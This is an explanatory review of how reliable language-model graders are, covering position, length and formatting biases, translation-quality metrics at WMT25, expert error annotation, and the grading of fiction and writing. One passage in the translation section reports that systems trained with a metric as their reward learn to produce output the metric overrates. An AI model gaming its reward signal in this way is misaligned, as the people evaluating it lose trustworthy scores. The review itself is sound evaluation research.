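To test for position bias, a researcher shows the grader the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a grader picks the same answer both times on 80, the first slot both times on 15, and the second slot both times on 5. Its verdict depends on order for 20% of pairs. The first slot wins 80 + 30 = 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, so the position bias, measured as the distance from one half, is 0.05. Preferences for the first and second slots cancel each other in the bias, but both count toward the share of verdicts that change with order, so a user needs both numbers.

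On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found biases ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 had a larger bias (0.083) than the older GPT-4o (0.045). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a bias of 0.125.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two highly repeatable but biased graders mentioned earlier, scored 0.992 and 0.988 for consistency across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Repeating a request with the answers in the same order reproduces the bias, so a repeatability test cannot detect it.

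Ties may inflate some of these bias figures. A tie doesn't count as a win for the first slot, so if ties stay in the total, a grader that rates 20% of pairs as ties and splits its other verdicts evenly gets a bias of 0.10. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs, which could produce a bias of at most 0.039, but its reported bias is 0.057. Either ties or a difference in the items used for the two tests could explain the excess.

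Order usually matters more when the answers are hard to tell apart. Across 16 graders, the median share of verdicts that changed with answer order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The share rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but it fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate graders on JudgeBench.

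*Judging the Judges* reports almost no position bias, at most 0.04, in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test compared identical answers, so a grader could notice the match and call a tie. It may therefore miss a bias that appears when the answers differ and neither is clearly better.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found the opposite, with GPT-4o-mini favouring answer A on 72% of questions. But Yagubyan acknowledges that the model's preference for its own answers could produce the same figure, because A was always GPT-4o-mini's answer and B was always GPT-4o's.

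### Layout, wording and scoring scale

The research organisation RAND has built software that automates such tests. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) took texts with known grades and used GPT-4o-mini to alter them and Gemini 3 Pro to check the alterations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick then graded the altered texts. Every type of alteration should leave the grade unchanged except the label flip, which rewrites a text so that the correct grade reverses.

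PERSUADE consists of school students' essays, scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether AI systems produce harmful content or assist misuse, and their grades are mostly yes or no. The table gives the four graders' average accuracy.

| Alteration | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact repeats) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
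| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indented lines | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than paraphrasing. But their accuracy figures compare each grade with the correct one, so they include mistakes the grader would have made on the original text. With the exact repeats as the baseline, layout changes clearly reduce accuracy only on HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduces accuracy far more than any layout change does. On PERSUADE, paraphrased essays apparently got more accurate grades than unaltered ones, probably by chance. Most tests used about ten texts, and with ten texts an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 30 points.

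The low essay scores also make the graders' errors seem larger than they are, because only an exact match counts. The average error in these tests ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 points. The label flips are more worrying because the graders did no better on FORTRESS than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, although some of the rewritten texts may not have reversed the correct grade as intended.

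The harness also edits records of AI agents at work, using the AgentHarm benchmark. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records into which the harness had inserted violations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each graded 14 of the 16 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, graded 11 correctly. On 16 records edited to comply with the rules, Gemini graded 12 correctly and the other three models each graded 15 correctly.

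The wording of the grader's instructions also matters. Yagubyan tried two versions of a prompt on ten questions, with 20 runs each, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second version also asked for step-by-step analysis, so the two differed in more than phrasing.

The scoring scale had a smaller effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed on each. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores consistently higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

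With 150 items, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the lead of 0–5 over 0–100 could easily be due to chance. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench answers and 0–100 best for judging sentence similarity. The human raters may account for part of the dip on 0–10. Reliability among the six male raters was 0.836 on that scale and 0.904 on 0–5, while the models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales.

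Using the same scale throughout probably matters more than choosing the 0–5 scale. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales, the average agreement between its scores was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench answers. Some of that disagreement is run-to-run noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

### Length and markdown

Two studies seem to disagree on whether graders favour long answers. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the grader's verdict. None of their 21 graders had a correlation above 0.0103, and they conclude that length has become a minor concern under standard pairwise prompts.

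*Judging the Judges* tested five graders on 50 constructed pairs of answers. Each pair had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A similar test used the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, with each pair shown in both orders. All five graders also appear in Norman and colleagues' study.

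| Grader | Length correlation, natural pairs | Length bias, expanded pairs | Markdown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The studies measure different things. Natural answers differ in accuracy, relevance and much else besides length, and graders base most verdicts on those differences. The answers in the constructed pairs differ in little besides length. Suppose a grader decides 90% of natural pairs on quality, regardless of length, and has a length bias of 0.40 on the other 10%. The longer answer would then win 52% of all comparisons, a correlation of about 0.04 if one records only which answer is longer.

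Even that is larger than anything Norman and colleagues found. Their correlations are surprisingly small, since two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, over 2,391 pairs. The way they combined the two answer orders may have cancelled part of the effect, so their result is weak evidence that length no longer matters.

The constructed test can overstate the problem, since a reader might reasonably prefer a fuller explanation even if it adds no facts. The graders also did not reward answers for length alone. On 25 pairs in which one answer was a truncated copy of the other, they chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

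On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. One of the two people wrote the paper, so the human figure is rough, but the gap is wide. The bias also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown for maths, but in creative writing their biases were only 0.25 and 0. Norman and colleagues did not measure formatting.

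A grader's bias toward long or formatted answers will rarely change the winner when one chatbot is much better than the other, but it could decide the ranking of two chatbots of similar quality.

### What each remedy removes

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, so a single score is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way and the mean of ten scores by about 0.4. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower when they switched off random sampling. They argue that the change caused the loss, but the loss was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every run, including position bias if the answers stay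 in the same order.

Swapping the order of the answers and combining the verdicts removes a general preference for one position. How contradictory verdicts are handled still matters a great deal. *Judging the Judges* counted them as ties and compared swapping with two other methods, asking for step-by-step reasoning and combining such reasoning with a rubric and swapping. The table shows agreement with the labels on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

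| Grader | Default | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
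| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |

Swapping the answer order helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt every grader on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels were ties, but every grader except Claude called ties in only 3% to 4% of comparisons, so some of the extra ties from swapping matched the labels. The loss on LLMBar comes from counting contradictory verdicts as ties, which is always an error there because one of the two verdicts must be right. Counting them as half a win for each answer would give the same average accuracy as a single run in random order and would still cancel the preference for one position. Swapping had little effect on the other biases, changing the markdown bias by at most 0.06 and the length bias by at most 0.16.

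Rewriting the prompt can reduce one bias but may increase another. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the markdown bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but it moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. Agreement with the reference labels can also improve while a bias gets worse. With the combined method, Llama's agreement with the MT-Bench labels rose by 4.5 points while its length bias grew from 0.44 to 0.56.

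*Judging the Judges* recommends putting both answers into the same format before grading, but does not test this. Using the same format should remove most of the markdown bias, but could discard tables or lists that help the reader. Adding a second grader is less promising for reducing this bias, because four of the five models, from three companies, strongly favoured markdown. It could help more with length bias, because Claude slightly preferred shorter answers and could offset some of the preference for longer ones in Llama or the two Gemini models.

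## Translation: zero-shot graders against trained metrics and professional linguists

Graders' errors can be studied more closely in translation than in chat, because experts can mark the exact words that are wrong. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected such annotations for years. Researchers have trained metrics on them and, since 2023, have tested prompted language models as graders of the same translations. They can therefore compare a zero-shot grader, a trained metric and a second human item by item.

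WMT uses two annotation schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error, name its type and rate its severity. A minor error generally lowers the score by one point and a major error by five. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error and its severity but not its type, then rate the translation from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect.

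Several metrics are trained on these human scores. COMET-22 grades a translation using the source text and a professional's reference translation, while CometKiwi-22 does not use a reference. Google's MetricX-25 is a version of the language model Gemma 3 fine-tuned on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. xCOMET gives a score and marks the spans that contain errors.

Some older metrics are not trained on ratings. chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare the two texts using embeddings, numerical representations of words inside a pretrained language model, so synonyms get some credit.

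### The WMT25 evaluation task

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. The target languages ranged from German and Chinese to Bhojpuri and Maasai. For 14 pairs, two people annotated each translation under ESA. The other two pairs, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, used MQM. The second set of ESA annotations arrived too late for the full analysis, so the main results use one person's score per translation.

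The organisers ran 12 language models as zero-shot graders. They gave each model the source text, the translation and the four anchor points of the ESA scale, and asked for only a whole number. They did not include a reference translation, which chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 all need.

To test how well a rater ranks whole translation systems, the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value, which is near 0 if system A is clearly better and near 1 if system B is. The same test on the rater's scores gives a second p-value, and the rater's credit for that pair is

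credit = 1 − |p(human) − p(rater)|

If the human scores give 0.02 and the rater's scores give 0.10, the credit is 0.92. If the rater's scores give 0.90 instead, the credit is 0.12. The final figure is the average credit over all pairs of systems.

The segment-level measure compares pairs of translations of the same passage. A rater is right about a pair if it puts the two in the same order as the human scores, or ties them when the humans did. The measure counts small differences between a rater's scores as ties, using the cut-off that gives that rater its best result.

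### Strong on systems, weak on segments

The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. "Prompted" raters are language models used without fine-tuning, though their prompts may be more elaborate than the organisers' zero-shot prompt.

| Rater | Type | Uses a reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | zero-shot | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | prompted | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
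| TASER-No-Ref (OpenAI o3) | prompted | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | zero-shot | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | prompted | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | untrained | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | untrained | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | untrained | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | trained | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | trained | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | trained | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

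Language models led at ranking systems, and GPT-4.1 did so with the plain zero-shot prompt. On single segments, the top three metrics were all untrained. Among the raters that used no reference, GEMBA-v2, the successor to the 2023 grader, had the best balance between ranking systems and judging single segments. It was also the best at ranking systems on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, with a score of 0.764.

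A grader can rank translation systems well but individual segments badly, because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose system A's translation is 3 points better than system B's on every segment, and the grader's errors on individual translations have a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single segment, the grader picks A 56% of the time, barely better than chance. When its scores are averaged over 200 segments, A comes out ahead 98% of the time.

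But if the same grader also gives every translation from B an extra 4 points, perhaps because of B's style, B wrongly comes out ahead more often as the test set grows, from 75% of the time over 200 segments to 98% over 2,000.

Smaller models can also rank translation systems well. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that prompted open models with under 30 billion parameters beat both conventional neural metrics and fine-tuned models at system level. The 2026 WMT findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

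### Doubts about the segment result

Trained metrics had led in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues call the success of the untrained metrics surprising and say it needs further analysis. The organisers point out that the 2025 source texts were deliberately difficult, that there were fewer segments per language pair, each as long as a paragraph, and that the languages and translation quality varied more than before. They also replaced soft pairwise accuracy with the simpler measure used until 2023, but this barely changed the system rankings, so it does not explain the untrained metrics' success.

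Access to a reference accounts for some of the gap. TASER uses the same model with and without a reference, and adding one raised its segment score from 0.499 to 0.549. That is close to YiSi-1's 0.558. The advantage depends on the quality of the reference. In three language pairs, human annotators had ranked the reference, a professional translation, well below the best machine output. The system-level scores of the untrained metrics were 0.14 to 0.16 lower in those pairs than in pairs with excellent references. GPT-4.1, which was not given a reference, scored only 0.03 lower.

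The zero-shot graders probably also lost many points to ties. The organisers included a probe called Sentinel-src, which scores a translation from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Its segment score of 0.193 should equal the share of pairs that the human annotator tied. Ranking translations at random without ties would then score about 0.40, half of the remaining 81%. Eleven of the 12 zero-shot graders scored below 0.40, including Claude 4, which was among the best at ranking systems.

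A grader that answers in whole numbers, with four anchor points to choose from, will often give two translations the same score. Suppose it ties half of all pairs at random and orders the rest correctly 75% of the time when the human had a preference. Its segment score would be

0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.40

This grader's output contains information about quality, but the grader scores no better than a random ordering. The adjustable cut-off cannot help, because it can create ties but not break them. The low figures for zero-shot graders are therefore partly due to how the organisers asked for the score. Ties cannot explain why the trained metrics fell behind, because those metrics produce continuous scores.

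GPT-4.1 had the best segment score of the 12 but did slightly worse than a second probe, Sentinel-cand, which scored 0.494 using only the translation. A metric without the source text cannot detect a fluent mistranslation, so a score near 0.49 is weak evidence that a rater has compared the two texts.

The human labels also add noise, because each ESA annotator worked quickly and alone. For 2026, WMT (2026) switched to "contrastive" ESA scores, for which annotators judge several translations of a text together. These scores should suit a measure that compares translations of the same segment.

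### Errors that raters share with systems and with one another

Some developers had tuned their translation systems against automatic metrics, for example by using a metric as the reward in training. Such a system learns to produce whatever the metric overrates. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. Tuning therefore explains less than half of the gap between COMET-22 and GPT-4.1. The organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any part in training it.

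Language models share errors too. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B annotate the WMT25 translations zero-shot. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators gave these a zero, and their agreement with one another was above 0.90 (Krippendorff's alpha). The models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, despite instructions to score the wrong language variety as zero. Agreement between models and humans was negative. A second model of this kind would have repeated the error.

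The WMT25 task's organisers tested how well raters could flag translations that the first annotator scored below 10. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations a rater catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For Egyptian Arabic, the second human scored 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. Flagging every translation would score about 76%, since most were bad. The models came closer to the second human on Serbian, where the common failure was using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Claude 4 73%, compared with 86% for the second human and 42% for COMET-22.

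Almaghout and colleagues compared how well humans agreed with each other and with Gemini across 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Humans agreed with each other significantly more than with Gemini in 20 combinations, and significantly less in 8. The other three models did worse than Gemini. Agreement between humans was also low nearly everywhere outside Egyptian Arabic, so exceeding it may be only a small achievement for a model.

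A trained metric can also pick up a language model's errors from its training data. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) trained one COMET metric on error annotations from GPT-4o and another on human annotations. On Chinese–English, the GPT-4o-trained metric had a higher ordinary correlation with human scores (0.513 against 0.470) but a lower rank correlation (0.381 against 0.410). On the near-perfect translations, which made up over half the test set, the GPT-4o-trained metric had a correlation of −0.157, so it tended slightly to rank better translations lower. The human-trained metric had a correlation of 0.019 on the same translations. Such a metric would not be a fully independent check on GPT-4o's grades, because it learned from GPT-4o's annotations.

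### Finding the errors themselves

Marking a translation's errors is a harder test for a grader than giving a single score, which can be right for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 source passages. Three professional linguists independently annotated every translation, taking a median of 14 minutes each. The researchers used two of the three annotations as the reference and scored the third linguist, less qualified annotators and automatic graders against them.

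Recall is the share of the reference errors that an annotator or grader finds. Precision is the share of its own marks that match a reference error, where an overlap of one character is enough for a match. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last column of the table shows how often each one identified the better of two translations, with scores calculated from the number and severity of errors. All the prompted graders except ORBIT-MC used GPT-5.4.

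| Annotator or grader | Worked examples in prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | n/a | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Non-expert assessor | n/a | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Original WMT annotator | n/a | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL (trained) | n/a | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM | yes | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| MQM guidelines as prompt | no | 24.0 | 51.8 | 32.8 | 60.0 |
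| ESA guidelines as prompt | no | 27.0 | 54.8 | 36.2 | 53.7 |
| ORBIT-SC (one call) | yes | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| ORBIT-MC (three models) | yes | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

Only the two graders prompted with human guidelines are zero-shot. GEMBA-MQM and both versions of ORBIT, the grader designed by Popov and colleagues, have worked examples in their prompts. The zero-shot graders beat the trained xCOMET-XXL but fell well short of the experts. Most of what they marked was correct, and their precision was higher than the third expert's, but they missed about three quarters of the errors.

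Two worked examples largely closed this gap. With GPT-5.2 and a short version of the instructions, adding them raised recall from 26.5 to 42.4, while precision rose only from 48.3 to 49.6. Several experts had agreed on the annotations in these examples. With ordinary WMT annotations as examples instead, F1 averaged 37.0, below the 39.3 of the researchers' best zero-shot prompt. Poor examples may be one reason few-shot prompting often disappoints. Almaghout and colleagues, for instance, found no benefit from it.

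The examples probably taught the model how thorough these experts were, as well as how to recognise errors. Popov's experts marked about 5.5 errors per translation. In Wang and colleagues' Chinese–English data, human annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment and zero-shot GPT-4o marked 3.3, so the model looked too strict. Whether a zero-shot grader marks too many errors or too few depends partly on whose annotations it is compared with.

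The original WMT annotators, who spent about 68 seconds per segment, found only 12.3% of the errors the experts marked. Their ranking accuracy was 42.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they marked so few errors that many pairs were tied. Most of WMT25 used annotations of this kind as the standard, which is another reason to be cautious about its segment-level results.

### Why merging error lists helps

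ORBIT-MC has Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write an error report, then has Claude merge the three reports. Popov and colleagues chose this over a majority vote because models may mark the same error with different boundaries or severities, which leaves no common item to vote on.

The three models had recalls of 47.8, 51.5 and 45.0 on their own, and the merged report reached 60.3. Its precision was 45.8, close to GPT-5.4's 46.2. For every 100 errors in the reference, GPT-5.4 alone makes about 111 marks, of which 51 or 52 match. The merged report has about 132 marks, of which 60 match. About nine of the 20 extra marks therefore match the reference, a rate of 44%. The third expert's precision was the same, which suggests that some of the unmatched marks are also real errors that the other experts did not mark.

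A second pass by a single model was less productive. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own report and added more error marks, recall rose to 58.4 but precision fell to 40.5. It added about 33 marks per 100 reference errors, and only about seven of them matched a reference error.

Merging works here because the models miss different errors, but their misses still overlap. If they were independent, at least one of the three models would find 86% of the errors:

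1 − (1 − 0.478) × (1 − 0.515) × (1 − 0.450) = 0.86

The merged report contained 60% of the errors. It missed the rest because some errors are hard for every model to detect, some are judgements that only one expert would make, and the merging model discards some correct marks. When GPT-5.4 did the merging instead of Claude, recall fell to 48.0%, lower than GPT-5.4 achieved alone.

Much of the gain also comes from merging several attempts, even if they all come from the same model. One call gave an F1 of 48.7, merging three runs of a single model gave 50.8, and merging three different models gave 52.1. The difference between the two merged results is small, and three runs of an earlier set-up with one model varied by almost three points. Adding two weaker models, Grok-4 and Kimi K2, raised recall to 62.6 but lowered precision to 42.1 and F1 to 50.3.

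### How far the expert-level result extends

ORBIT's lead over the experts depends on how strictly marks must match. Under a rule that gives partial credit for how much two marks overlap, the third expert's F1 falls to about 40. ORBIT-SC loses its lead under this rule, scoring 36.8 with Claude and 39.6 with Gemini, because the models tend to mark longer stretches of text than the experts do. Popov and colleagues also tuned the prompt and the merging method on the same 600 translations they used for the reported results, which may inflate the scores.

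They therefore tested the finished graders on five other language pairs. The table shows F1, with a second human annotator for comparison.

| Language pair | Annotation | Second human | GEMBA-MQM | ORBIT-SC | ORBIT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MQM | 35.7 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 42.9 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Czech–German | ESA | 27.2 | 19.3 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
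| English–Italian | ESA | 22.6 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 16.7 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

ORBIT still did well against the detailed MQM annotations, but merging added almost nothing. Under ESA, where annotators mark far fewer errors, merging sometimes reduced F1. On English–Italian, ORBIT-MC found 70.1% of the human marks, but only 10.5% of its marks matched a human mark. These figures cannot show how many of the unmatched marks were false alarms and how many were errors the annotators missed.

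The practical case for such a grader is mostly its low price. Popov and colleagues estimate that annotating 10,000 translations costs $48,920 with one expert per translation, $1,720 with ORBIT-MC and $85 with ORBIT-SC on GPT-5.4. A cheap grader could also reduce the human annotation needed without replacing it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) studies this use.

### Finding more errors without ranking better

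ORBIT-MC found more errors than the third expert but picked the better translation less often (69.3% of pairs against 75.3%). With 300 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the expert's lead is probably real, but not certain. When the graders scored accuracy and fluency directly instead of adding up errors, ORBIT-MC matched the expert on accuracy (67.7% against 67.3%) and was slightly ahead on fluency (73.7% against 70.0%).

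A grader can find every error in two translations and still rank them wrongly if it misjudges how severe the errors are. Suppose translation A has one major error, which deducts five points, and translation B has four minor errors, which deduct one point each, so B is better. A grader that finds all five errors but labels the major one minor will deduct one point from A and four from B, and choose A. People often make such mistakes too. GPT-5.4 found 74.7% of the experts' major errors, but only 61.3% when the count is limited to those it also rated at least moderately severe. For the third expert, the figures were 65.3% and 54.0%.

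Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, with the ORBIT-SC prompt, chose the better translation in 74.7% of pairs, almost as often as the expert and more often than the merged report. Some graders also chose better when given both translations at once. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 68.0% to 73.3%, although it found fewer of the errors, with recall falling from 38.9 to 32.5.

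## Fiction and research: quality that only experts can judge

Graders of short stories and research proposals can only be compared with readers' opinions, and readers disagree. An expert who marks a translation error can point to the words in the source text that the translator got wrong, but a short story has no source text, and a research proposal has no results until somebody carries it out.

A zero-shot grader can score badly on these tasks because the labels are too noisy for any grader to match, because the raters followed conventions that the grader's instructions left out, or because the grader can't recognise the quality in question. If another scorer predicts the same labels well, noise is not the main problem. If new instructions reverse the same model's verdicts, the original instructions probably left out a convention. If a stronger model does better with the same instructions,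 the weaker one lacked ability.

### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built 2,480 test pairs from these stories and treated the story with more votes as better. Both stories in a pair had at least ten votes, and their totals differed by at least a quarter. The winner was always the later post, so it could not have won by being online longer. Winners were initially longer in 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

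Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten zero-shot graders, picked the winner in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 70% and Llama 3.1 8B only 58%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained as a reward model on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the reward model's five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be chance. The zero-shot graders benefited somewhat, if indirectly, from labels because the researchers tried six prompts on 500 labelled pairs and kept the most accurate one for each model family.

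The 20-point gap between the two small Llama models suggests that training taught the reward model what this forum's voters like. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. Training can also teach a scorer the quirks of its labels. A smaller reward model trained without length balancing learned to prefer the longer story in most cases.

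They do not report how often an individual reader picks the more popular story, so the highest score a grader could reach is unknown. Votes also reflect things other than quality, such as social motives, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-class.

To test whether the reward model could also judge machine-written fiction, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories from 40 of the prompts. They showed crowd workers the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The 57% is not directly comparable with the earlier 78%, because single readers are harder to predict than vote totals, but the margin is still small for stories at opposite ends of the reward model's ranking.

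### Writing scored by trained annotators

WritingPreferenceBench uses trained annotators' scores instead of votes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models, in genres from poetry to advertising. They removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact, and annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and writing quality.

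The 14 zero-shot graders chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 58.2% for the seven reward models. Four of the reward models return a score directly and averaged 52.7%, while the other three, from the RM-R1 series, write out their reasoning before they judge. The table shows accuracy for ten of the 21 scorers.

| Scorer | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
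| Doubao 1.5 Pro | zero-shot | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | zero-shot | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | direct reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | zero-shot | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | direct reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
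| OpenAI o3 | zero-shot | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| AceMath-7B | direct reward model | 46.8% | 53.5% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style requires explicit reasoning. The 81.8% accuracy they give for reasoning reward models in their abstract is from one model in one language. The three reasoning reward models average 67% in English, where two of them score below the best zero-shot graders. OpenAI's o3 also reasons at length before answering, but it did worse than chance.

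Differences in training are a more likely explanation, but the paper does not describe the reward models' training data, so it is unclear whether the best one had learned from preferences about writing. AceMath's low score is unsurprising because its developers built it to judge mathematics. Its English results also match those of a larger Skywork model exactly in seven of the eight genres. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the 52.7% average doubtful.

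Noisy labels cannot explain the zero-shot graders' results, because no scorer could reach 81.8% on labels that were mostly noise. But length may explain part of that score. Although the researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, which would help a scorer that favoured long texts. The relative difference is smaller in Chinese, where the best model also scored lower.

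The zero-shot graders probably made some of their errors because they weren't given the annotators' conventions. Their instructions named creativity, style and emotional resonance. The annotators had eight hours of training and detailed guidelines, which told them, for example, to mark down texts in which every paragraph opens with a subheading. Several zero-shot graders favoured such formatting in the chat tests. A grader whose taste was opposite to the annotators' would score below 50%, and o3's 42% on 600 Chinese pairs is too low to be chance. Position bias could also have shifted some scores, because the paper does not mention showing the pairs in both orders.

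On English scripts, 13 of the 14 zero-shot graders scored below 50%, and three from different companies each scored 17.4%. On the same scripts, RM-Mistral-7B scored 78.3% and the best reasoning reward model scored 85.9%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 23 pairs. Even so, a second zero-shot grader would mostly have confirmed the first one's mistakes, while either reward model would have caught many of them.

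### Paper sections compared with the originals

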